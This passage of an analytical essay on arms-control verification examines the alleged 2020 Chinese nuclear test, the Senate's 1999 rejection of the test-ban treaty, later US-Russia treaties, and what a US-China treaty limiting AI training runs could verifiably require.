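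His colleague Christopher Yeaw supplied more details on February 17. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the treaty's network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur at 9:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw said it corresponded to a 10-ton nuclear explosion if the device had been packed in hard rock, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The formula above gives a yield of about 5 tons, so these estimates are rough.

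China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The claim about a pretext had some basis, but a motive for making the accusation would not make it false. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno brought up the Chinese test while explaining what Trump had meant.

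The CTBTO at first said it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear test. On February 17, it added that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", both far smaller than a 500-ton explosion. It couldn't determine their cause from the data alone. The two statements are compatible because the first covered only events large enough for the CTBTO to identify as tests.

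### What independent experts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found the 9:18 signal in its own analysis. Explosions push rock outward in all directions and mostly produce compressional waves, while earthquakes slide rock sideways and produce stronger shear waves. This event had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mostly from one good station. NORSAR could not confirm or refute the allegation.

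Larger events are much easier to identify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the seismic waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in 2022 with those from earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that they looked more like the earthquakes' waves. They were about 100 times stronger than those from the 2020 event, and stations across Central Asia had recorded them.

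The seismologist Ivan Kitov applied a more sensitive method to the 2020 data in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), searching the network's recordings for waves resembling those of known events in the region. His program found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on June 22, where the network's official bulletin listed one. Analysts had not checked these results by hand, and he ran the search without knowing the time of the alleged test, so it doesn't settle the case, but it does show that small events are common in that part of China. Two-thirds of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours, but weapons testers tend to work during the day too.

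SWP considers the evidence inconclusive but interprets it more confidently than the seismologists do. It argues that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity would produce two signals 12 seconds apart. That is possible, but the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometers apart. A cavity collapses where the explosion was, so SWP's explanation requires at least one location to be badly wrong. One may well be, since NORSAR couldn't locate the event precisely either. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to place the event at the test site, and Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, put both events more than 100 kilometers away from it.

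SWP says that an explosion as large as 200 to 400 tons was probably nuclear, but it gets that yield by multiplying 10 tons by 20 to 40, which already assumes that China decoupled a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the event could have been a few tons of ordinary explosives, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

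Satellite images don't help much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and China could have tested elsewhere or underground without leaving visible traces.

The best argument for the American claim is evidence that outsiders can't see. Ford finds the claim "highly credible" and points out that officials seem to know what yields China was planning, which they could not have learned from seismometers. He also recalls that the State Department's 2020 report, drafted before the alleged test, raised concerns about Lop Nur and included more information in a secret annex. Ford helped prepare that report, so he knows more than most commentators, but he is defending his own earlier work.

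The April 2025 compliance report also gives reason for caution, because it did not mention Chinese testing even though it was published almost five years after the event. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret the old data, which would explain some of the delay.

The public evidence makes an explosion plausible and a nuclear one possible. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that recordings from China's own large earthquake-monitoring network could settle the matter, but China has not released them. In its 2020 report, the United States also complained that China frequently blocked data from its stations in the treaty's network.

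### Inspections that nobody can request

Opponents of the treaty can cite this episode to argue that a decoupled test of a few hundred tons may have gone unidentified for years, as they had warned in 1999. Supporters can answer that a station in the treaty's network picked up the signal, and that the treaty provides inspections for this kind of dispute.

Floyd makes the supporters' argument that the network "was never meant to stand alone" and that consultations and inspections would cover explosions below 500 tons, down to just above zero. But consultations and inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force. The same was true of the exchange of yield data under the 1974 treaty.

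Floyd probably overstates how well the smallest tests can be verified. Inspectors can look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, and can test for radioactive gas. A decoupled test of several hundred tons might leave such traces, but a supercritical experiment inside a sealed steel vessel might leave none. Even if inspectors found the vessel, that would not show whether the experiment had been supercritical.

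The 2020 event would also have been hard to inspect. An inspection area may span at most 50 kilometers, and the two locations the CTBTO gave for the event are farther apart than that, so one inspection could not have covered both. Inspectors would have needed a better location first, perhaps from China's own seismometers.

The organization and the United States are still working on detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists recently set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize a decoupled test. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

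Governments could also open their test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to Nevada, but Russia and China declined. The Trump administration relied on the treaty's network to accuse China, but had not paid the American contribution for 2026 by August, according to SWP.

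## Did verification decide senators' votes?

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with Robert Byrd of West Virginia answering "present". The next day Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, told reporters that some very thoughtful senators had found the treaty "not verifiable" and "fundamentally flawed", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

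The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Better monitoring could have saved it only if 19 more senators would have voted yes once they trusted the monitoring. That is unlikely, given what the opponents said and when they made up their minds.

### Forty-two promises

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for two years. He wanted the administration to submit two other agreements first, one on missile defense and one on climate change, a condition unrelated to monitoring.

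In the spring of 1999, Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and a few colleagues began asking like-minded senators how they would vote. They avoided anyone who might reveal the effort. Their staff prepared thick briefing books and arranged meetings with weapons scientists and former defense secretaries who opposed the treaty. Kyl said he had the 34 votes he needed by September 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, whose author had campaigned for the treaty. By the end of the month he had 42.

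The Democrats didn't know this. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota was threatening to hold up other Senate business until the treaty came to a vote, and Lott suddenly offered a vote at short notice. The Democrats accepted on October 1. The agreement allowed 14 hours of debate and a single amendment from each party's leaders. Committees held three days of hearings the following week, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

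The October hearings can't have persuaded the 42 senators who had already promised to vote no. Their reasons may still have been sincere, since the text had been public for three years and they could have studied it. But most of them had probably heard the case against the treaty in much more detail than the case for it.

### What Kyl and Helms said

Kyl opened the debate on October 8 with a long speech (Congressional Record, 1999). He started with a letter from six former secretaries of defense, who wrote that the treaty would have "one dominant, inescapable result": the United States would slowly lose confidence in its own nuclear weapons. Kyl explained that plutonium and other materials decay, that engineers would have to replace aging parts, and that without tests they could not be sure the new parts worked. He then said that only one of the nine types of American warhead had all six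 available safety features, and that adding the missing features to the others would require testing. Next, he argued that a ban wouldn't stop Iran or North Korea, since a country can build a simple bomb without testing it.

Kyl called the treaty "totally unverifiable" only after all this. He explained more carefully that effective verification required "high confidence that militarily significant cheating will be detected in a timely manner", which is close to the standard Paul Nitze had given the Senate in 1988. But Kyl defined a militarily significant test as any test that helps a country maintain or improve its weapons, and he said that even experiments releasing less energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive were "very useful". By that definition, nearly every nuclear test is significant, and monitors would have to detect explosions too small for any sensor.

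Kyl also offered a milder version of his objection. He supposed "for the sake of argument" that other countries would need tests above 1 kiloton to develop a new weapon, and said a country could hide such a test by decoupling it. He assumed that decoupling would reduce the seismic signal by the largest factor anyone had recorded, but the objection was still serious, and better monitoring could have weakened it.

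Helms listed five problems with the treaty in his speech, also in the Congressional Record, and verification came last. The other four concerned American weapons and equipment. Without tests, he said, the United States would lose confidence in its warheads and could not rebuild them with modern technology, add new designs, or properly protect its satellites and computers against nuclear explosions. He rejected the counterargument that Russia and China would face the same restrictions. The United States had often built new warheads in response to developments such as better air defenses, he argued, and a test ban would not stop other countries from making such improvements.

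Perfect monitoring would have resolved only the last of Helms's five objections, because the treaty would still have required the United States to stop testing.

Some people in Washington explained the vote as isolationism or a wish to embarrass Clinton. In *The Real Story*, Kyl answered them with a line attributed to Freud: "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar." He then gave his reasons in much the same order as in his speech, from the reliability of American weapons to verification and enforcement at the end.

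The charge that opponents use verification to hide their real objections therefore fits Kyl and Helms badly. They set an unattainable standard, at least in Kyl's stricter version, and Kyl knew nobody could meet it, but they spent most of their speeches on their other objections. The charge fits Lott's remark to the press better, since he mentioned verification but not the aging warheads, though one sentence at a press conference is not much evidence.

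### Certainty about what?

John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, made the plainest demand for proof in the debate. His demand concerned American warheads rather than foreign tests.

The Clinton administration planned to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them through *stockpile stewardship*, a program of computer simulation and laboratory experiments that cost about $4.5 billion a year. On October 7, the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Warner's committee that they could not guarantee the program would succeed. In response to a question from Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, they said they would rely on it if Congress fully funded it and the president could withdraw from the treaty if it failed.

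On the Senate floor the next day, Warner read out page 50 of the hearing transcript, where two directors estimated that their tools would be in good shape between 2005 and 2010 and the third thought it might take 10 to 20 years. Joseph Biden, who led the treaty's supporters in the debate, read out pages 59 and 60, where the directors accepted the program as a substitute for testing. Warner then asked whether the Senate should approve such a treaty unless the evidence was "overwhelming, and beyond a reasonable doubt", and added, "Give us the certainty to make that step."

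Nobody could have given him that. The directors said in a joint statement the same day that there could "never be a guarantee", although they were confident that a properly funded program would work.

Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty, used a different standard. In a speech printed elsewhere in that day's Congressional Record, he conceded that monitors would miss some low-yield tests and that the stewardship program was not perfect. But he thought the country had to compare the risks of joining the treaty with those of staying out. He told the Senate, with Warner present, that Warner had privately agreed that the evidence could justify either vote. He and Warner seem to have disagreed more about which side had to prove its case than about the facts.

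Biden pointed out that both parties were inconsistent about scientific evidence. Republicans, he said, trusted American scientists to build a shield against nuclear missiles but not to maintain warheads without testing them. He admitted that many Democrats trusted scientists to maintain the warheads but not to build the shield.

Claims about warheads were as open to dispute as those about monitoring. Kyl said that a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to fix problems. In response, the Arms Control Association's article cites a 1996 study by the weapons laboratories, which found that tests had uncovered less than 1 percent of some 830 defects. The two figures are compatible because the first counts designs and the second counts individual defects, and a test may be needed to check a repair even when the defect was found another way.

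### Republicans who wanted to wait

Some Republicans who voted no were unhappy about the procedure. Richard Lugar of Indiana, one of the party's leading supporters of arms control, complained that the Senate had reduced months of work to a few days and that many senators knew little about the treaty. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska said senators were "trapped in a political swamp". John McCain of Arizona said he would prefer to delay the vote but had to oppose the treaty "at this time".

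On October 12, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, asked their leaders to put off the vote. Clinton had already asked in writing for a delay. Lott and Helms also wanted him to promise not to bring the treaty back while he was president, and he refused. Lott nearly accepted a compromise from the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, but postponement required every senator's consent, and Kyl, Helms and a few others said they would object.

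Bob Smith of New Hampshire, one of this group, explained in a speech that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty and go on blaming its opponents, and that "there is no conservative victory in that". Democrats made a last attempt, through a procedural vote, to keep the treaty off the floor. Every Republican sided with Lott, including the four who then voted for the treaty.

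Delay would have suited a senator whose main worry was monitoring. Most of the treaty's monitoring network did not exist yet, and a later Senate could have judged it on its performance. The opponents who blocked the delay wanted to defeat the treaty while they had the votes. Biden told the Senate just before the roll call that the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). That was probably true of Helms, but it was not true of Lugar, who voted the same way.

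### The treaty without monitoring

Kyl argued in 1999 that the vote would help American diplomats, because they could now credibly say that a "rigorous Senate" insisted on "more effective provisions". But the next nuclear arms treaty with Russia contained no monitoring provisions.

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. Each country promised to reduce its deployed long-range warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to none on March 6, 2003 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*, 2003).

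Kyl called the treaty "a masterstroke". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Verification, GOP style* (2010) quotes him praising the three-page document for leaving out the "monitoring provisions that weighed down past arms control treaties". Warner, who had wanted certainty in 1999, was glad that the two governments had rejected the "cold war mentality of distrust and hostility". John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an amendment to add verification requirements, and Kyl was one of 50 senators who voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jon Kyl vs. Jon Kyl on New START* (2009).

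Secretary of State Colin Powell (2002) defended the lack of verification provisions, telling the Foreign Relations Committee that American security and the new relationship with Russia "do not require such provisions". The treaty also demanded so little that neither country would have gained much by cheating. Levin explained in the Congressional Record (2003) that neither country had to destroy a single warhead. They could put the warheads in storage, they had to meet the limit only on the last day of 2012, and the treaty expired that same day. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice. Bush had said repeatedly that he didn't need a treaty at all.

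Inspectors were also still visiting Russian bases under the 1991 START treaty, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that the treaty's rules helped verify the Moscow Treaty. But START was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline, and Levin told the Senate that nobody knew what would happen after that.

Kyl's positions in 1999 and 2003 could be consistent if he demanded more proof when the United States gave up more. The test ban would have permanently ended testing that he thought the country needed, while the Moscow Treaty required it to give up almost nothing. His argument about trust is harder to reconcile. In October 1999, he told the Senate that Russia did not have a good record of keeping arms control agreements, and cited a newspaper report that it was believed to have just carried out a nuclear test. In 2003, he welcomed a treaty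 that assumed "a degree of trust". Relations had improved, particularly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Russia's past record was the same.

Democrats relaxed their standards too. Kucia reports in *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* that several strongly criticized the treaty's provisions, yet none voted against it. Lugar and Biden, who managed the debate, opposed any change to the text because they wanted both countries to approve it quickly. Their preference for a weak treaty over none was reasonable, but it means that supporters of arms control also accepted a treaty without verification when they wanted it.

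### New START

In November 2009, two weeks before START expired, Kyl warned that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces. He said a simple five-year extension would have been better. The Center, which favored a new treaty, answered that he had apparently raised no objection when the Bush administration decided against an extension in 2007 and 2008.

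Paula DeSutter, Bush's senior official for verification, changed her position more clearly. In 2007, she told Reuters that many of START's provisions "are no longer necessary". In 2010, she criticized President Obama for letting START lapse and argued that verification under its replacement, New START, was inadequate.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, only 150 below the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range. So the argument that the Moscow Treaty required little also applies to New START's warhead limit, though New START limited missiles and bombers too. New START also restored inspections. Since 2003, Russia had fought a war with Georgia, the old inspections had ended, and a Democrat had become president. Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to the first President Bush, thought that some Republicans "just don't want to give Obama a victory". The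 timing fits his explanation and the others equally well.

The critics' objections in 2010 were much more specific than Warner's demand for certainty. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, set out several in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4833* (2010). START had produced about 600 inspections in 15 years, or 40 a year, while New START allowed 18 a year. Inspectors would no longer watch Russia destroy its missiles. They would inspect the debris afterwards, and Inhofe feared Russia could show them the same debris more than once. They would also need to give 24 hours' notice instead of nine. He proposed tripling the number of inspections to 54 a year.

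Kerry, who by then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the old inspectors had covered about 70 sites in four countries. The remaining weapons were now at 35 sites, all in Russia. Ten of the 18 new inspections also combined two jobs that had previously required separate visits, so the 18 were equivalent to about 28 old ones.

| | START | New START |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections a year | 40 | 18 |
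| Sites to inspect | 70 | 35 |
| Inspections per site each year | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Inspections per site, counting combined visits as two | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Most of the decline that worried Inhofe disappears after adjusting for the number of sites. His points about debris and notice don't depend on the number of sites, so this comparison doesn't answer them.

Inhofe's best argument was that cheating matters more when arsenals are small. Hiding 200 warheads would add about 3 percent to a Russian arsenal of 6,000 but 13 percent to one of 1,550. Harold Brown, whose "double bind" had reassured senators about SALT II, made the same point to the Senate in 1991. Robert Gates, a Republican whom Obama had kept on as defense secretary, judged that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale. He based this partly on New START's verification rules and partly on the ability of American forces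 to survive an attack and strike back. By Inhofe's reasoning, senators should have been most worried in 2003, when they approved a much bigger reduction with no inspections of its own.

Other critics complained about what New START left out. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists telemetry exchanges and production monitoring, both of which START had provided. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Bush administration had already dropped permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory from the treaty proposal it gave the Russians in November 2008.

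Inspectors could easily have carried out the 54 visits a year that Inhofe's amendment called for. Kerry objected that Russia would demand the same number, and that each visit would stop work at an American base for at least two days. Changing the treaty's text would also have sent it back to Moscow, so the amendment could have killed the treaty even though its demand was practical. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute, pointed out that rejecting New START would not improve verification. By December 2010, the United States had gone a year without an inspection in Russia, and defeating the treaty would have extended that gap.

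### What did win votes

Senators can approve a treaty on conditions that bind their own government without changing what other countries have agreed to. In 1997, the Clinton administration negotiated nearly two dozen such conditions for the Chemical Weapons Convention with skeptical Republicans, and the Senate approved the convention despite fierce conservative opposition. Lott voted for it, and the angry reaction from conservatives left him determined not to repeat the experience.

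Two years later, the limit of one amendment per party prevented the same kind of bargaining over the test ban, which reassured Helms that Democrats could not make the treaty acceptable to wavering Republicans. If any part of the 1999 campaign was a blocking tactic, the amendment limit was a better example than the argument about seismometers.

The Democrats used their one amendment to attach six safeguards that Clinton had announced in 1995. Two were promises of better monitoring and intelligence. The other four were promises to fund the stewardship program, keep the weapons laboratories modern, preserve the ability to resume testing, and consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an important warhead. Clinton evidently thought senators needed more reassurance about American weapons than about foreign cheating. But he had drawn up the safeguards himself, and his administration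 never bargained over them with the Republicans whose votes it needed.

New START's supporters had more time to bargain, and bargained mostly over money. Kyl pressed the administration for months to spend more on the factories and laboratories that maintain American warheads. In November 2010, he called its latest offer "a step in the right direction" but would not commit himself, according to The Moscow Times' *Key U.S. Lawmaker Noncommittal New START* (2010). The Council for Livable World's *Kyl Forced to Rely on New START Supporters* (2010) lists verification, missile defense, long-range conventional weapons and Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons among his concerns that December.

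The Senate approved New START on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted no, even though he had got much of what he asked for on spending. He had also openly stated other objections, and the administration had not met all of them, so his vote does not show that no concession would have satisfied him.

Spending on the nuclear weapons complex probably did more to win over other Republicans. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's former secretary of state, supported the treaty in a newspaper article that one senator summarized in the Congressional Record (2010). Her first condition was that the United States modernize the complex, and she praised Kyl's efforts to obtain this. The Heritage Foundation paper *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 2011) also describes the spending as a way to get the Senate's consent. Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican who voted yes,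 gave some of the credit to the process and thanked the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee for accommodating senators from April onwards (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010). Republicans in 1999 had complained about having no such process.

More money for warheads addresses the fear that the United States will let its own forces decay while it complies with a treaty, but it does not help detect Russian violations. That fear was the first objection Kyl raised in 1999, and Sam Nunn had raised it about SALT II 20 years earlier.

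### Did better monitoring change anyone's mind?

Monitoring of nuclear tests improved a great deal after 1999, as the detection of North Korea's first, sub-kiloton test showed. An opponent who had objected in 1999 mainly that monitors could miss a 1-kiloton test had some reason to reconsider.

Spring wrote in May 2011 that a zero-yield ban had been impossible to verify in 1999 and "remains so today". He quoted Ellen Tauscher, the Obama administration's senior arms control official, who had admitted that a country might carry out a test too small to detect, although she thought this far-fetched. Spring was right that no network can verify zero yield, but a treaty held to that standard will fail whether the smallest detectable explosion is 1 kiloton or 10 tons. Verification was only one of his five substantive objections. Two others concerned American nuclear weapons, as most of Helms's objections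 had.

Henry Kissinger did change his position. He had written against approval on the day of the 1999 vote, but in January 2007 he and three other former officials published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* calling for a bipartisan effort to ratify the treaty, "taking advantage of recent technical advances". They did not specify whether these advances were in monitoring or in maintaining warheads without testing.

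The Senate has not voted on the treaty since 1999, so the senators who called it unverifiable then have not had to vote on it with the improved network in place.

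## What could be demanded of an AI treaty that no treaty could supply?

No treaty limiting AI training has come before the Senate, so there are no votes to examine. But researchers have written enough about monitoring to separate the demands such a treaty could meet from those it couldn't. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, described one such treaty in his August 2026 article. The United States and China would each declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computing and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would forbid undeclared runs above that size. Neither country would have to stop or slow its work, but each would get warning of what the other was building.

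In a training run, thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers measure a run's size by counting arithmetic operations. Daley doesn't set a threshold, so this example uses 10²⁶ operations, the level above which an American executive order temporarily required companies to report their models. Under the assumptions about chip speed and power in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual reference for comparison, would need about ten weeks for a run of that size and would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

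The choice of threshold affects almost everything else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training outright above a set threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

### What monitors could check

Satellites can find large data centers because chips produce heat. A facility drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automated classifier detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four.

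Chips are easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory used with them, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

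Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could start this immediately if they allowed the access. Timed signals exchanged between chips and servers in known places could also verify the chips' locations. That would reduce the need for visits, but the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

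Counting chips doesn't show what they have been used for. Operators would have to keep a record of every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both governments trust, to check whether the results match. Operators would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for an undeclared run.

Suppose a data center with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available a month, and inspectors can account for 90 percent of those hours. At Parshall's chip speeds, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours would take about two years to add up to a run that size. If the treaty's threshold were 10²⁵ operations instead, they would take less than three months. Whether the same records are adequate can therefore depend on the treaty's threshold.

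### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. Governments could begin these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that take measurements such as power use. The report concludes that a determined operator could probably get around the equipment until engineers solve a long list of problems.

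Scher and Thiergart likewise thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. But they pointed out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can walk around a data center and question its staff don't need a perfectly secure chip.

Research since then has made some of the equipment look more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a power meter that inspectors could attach to a data center's supply. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, about once a second, while answering users' questions does not. In simulations, the meter recognized at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. Its false alarm rate was 1 percent, so a meter reporting every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. Combining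 a day's readings reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run and still caught at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs. But nobody has yet shown that the method works this well in a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Recognizing training is easier than measuring it. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), found that a verifier can tell little from power readings alone about how much computing took place. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work as large as everything the machine could have done in the declared format. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under tight restrictions, the uncertainty fell to about 6 percent of the machine's capacity.

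*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without first building a processor that both governments trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are cautious about how soon governments could use such tools, because the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

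AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares starting an unapproved run with inspectors on site to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for declared data centers, but inspectors can only work at sites they know about.

### Sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared chips to be the hardest problem. They think monitors could find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find. They could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their estimate of what monitors can find rests on a single study of public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

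Tracking AI chips would narrow the search without completing it. Even a treaty that accounted for 99 percent of the world's AI chips would miss about 200,000 of them, ten times as many as the example run needs. The plan to end the production of bomb material had the same weakness, since a tenth of the American stockpile was enough for 1,000 bombs. It is fair for a critic to question this margin of error.

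Inspectors could also visit buildings at random. Parshall calculated how many inspections the United States would need each year to have a given chance of finding at least one site involved in an undeclared run within two years. The table gives rounded figures for the scenarios he considers worst for the inspectors.

| Size of the undeclared run | 90% chance of finding a site | 95% chance | 99% chance |
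| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 33,000 inspections a year | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more equipment. American workplace safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage most of these numbers on its own territory. A 100 percent chance of finding a run would require inspectors to visit every candidate building and recognize the equipment every time. Even then, they would only know what was there on the day they visited.

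Two rival governments might not agree to such numbers. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle on a number of annual inspections between three and seven, and New START allowed 18 a year. Neither is a precedent for thousands of foreign inspections a year. China and the United States could each inspect their own buildings, but then each would have to trust the other's inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their study doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

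### Software, purpose and copies

Software improvements reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and Parshall assumes a current rate of about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the example threshold. The two governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller training runs. In Parshall's table, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ increases the number of inspections about sixfold.

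Monitoring the research itself would be even harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the software innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable". He concedes this even though he helped draft a treaty that would restrict such research. He adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers still need big, visible clusters to find out which are worth using.

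A threshold on training also leaves out some ways of making AI more capable. Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it has more computing time to reason about each question. He therefore treats large training runs as a useful warning sign for now, not a permanent measure of what a country's AI can do.

Monitors would also have trouble telling what a computation was for. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. This matters less in the example agreement, because a country would have to declare a large run whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to tell training from other work and measure its size, but they wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

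A treaty that banned "dangerous" models would be much harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will cause harm. Similarly, Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors might confirm that everyone had obeyed a computing limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer.

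Anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them, a problem that missiles don't raise. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a data center, and to monitor that data center closely. Once a copy has left, inspectors can watch a government delete the original without learning whether other copies exist. Detection has to come during the training run, because finding out after a country has trained and copied a model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning".

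### Attainable and unattainable demands

A critic of a treaty could turn each of these uncertainties into either a demand that engineers and diplomats could work on or one that nobody could satisfy.

| Subject | A demand that a treaty could meet | A demand that no treaty could meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared sites | A stated chance of finding a run of a stated size within a stated time | Proof that no undeclared training exists anywhere |
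| Chips | Tracking of new chips from the factory, and a count of older ones within a stated margin | The location of every chip ever sold |
| Software | A threshold that both governments review every year | A guarantee that no smaller run will ever match today's largest |
| Purpose | Checks that a declared job was the kind of work the operator described | Proof that the model will never have a military use |
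| Copies | Monitoring from the first day of a run, and strict security for the weights | Proof that nobody has kept a copy |

Each attainable demand allows for a stated amount of error. These demands may still be expensive, and one government may refuse them. Several also depend on equipment that isn't ready, so a critic could reasonably want to see it working before ratification, but he should be able to name the test that would satisfy him.

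### Does "militarily significant" still mean anything?

Harold Brown used his "double bind" argument to assure senators that any cheating too small to detect would be too small to matter. The argument is less reassuring for an AI treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 20,000 chips, which could complete the example run in about ten weeks. How much that run would matter depends on how far the declared runs have moved ahead of it.

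Timing is a bigger difference. American intelligence took about two years to estimate the size of the SS-19 missile, which was tolerable because a new missile took about ten years to develop. An estimate that took two years would come too late for a ten-week training run. For AI, "in time to respond" would have to mean within weeks, and the two governments would have to agree on a response beforehand.

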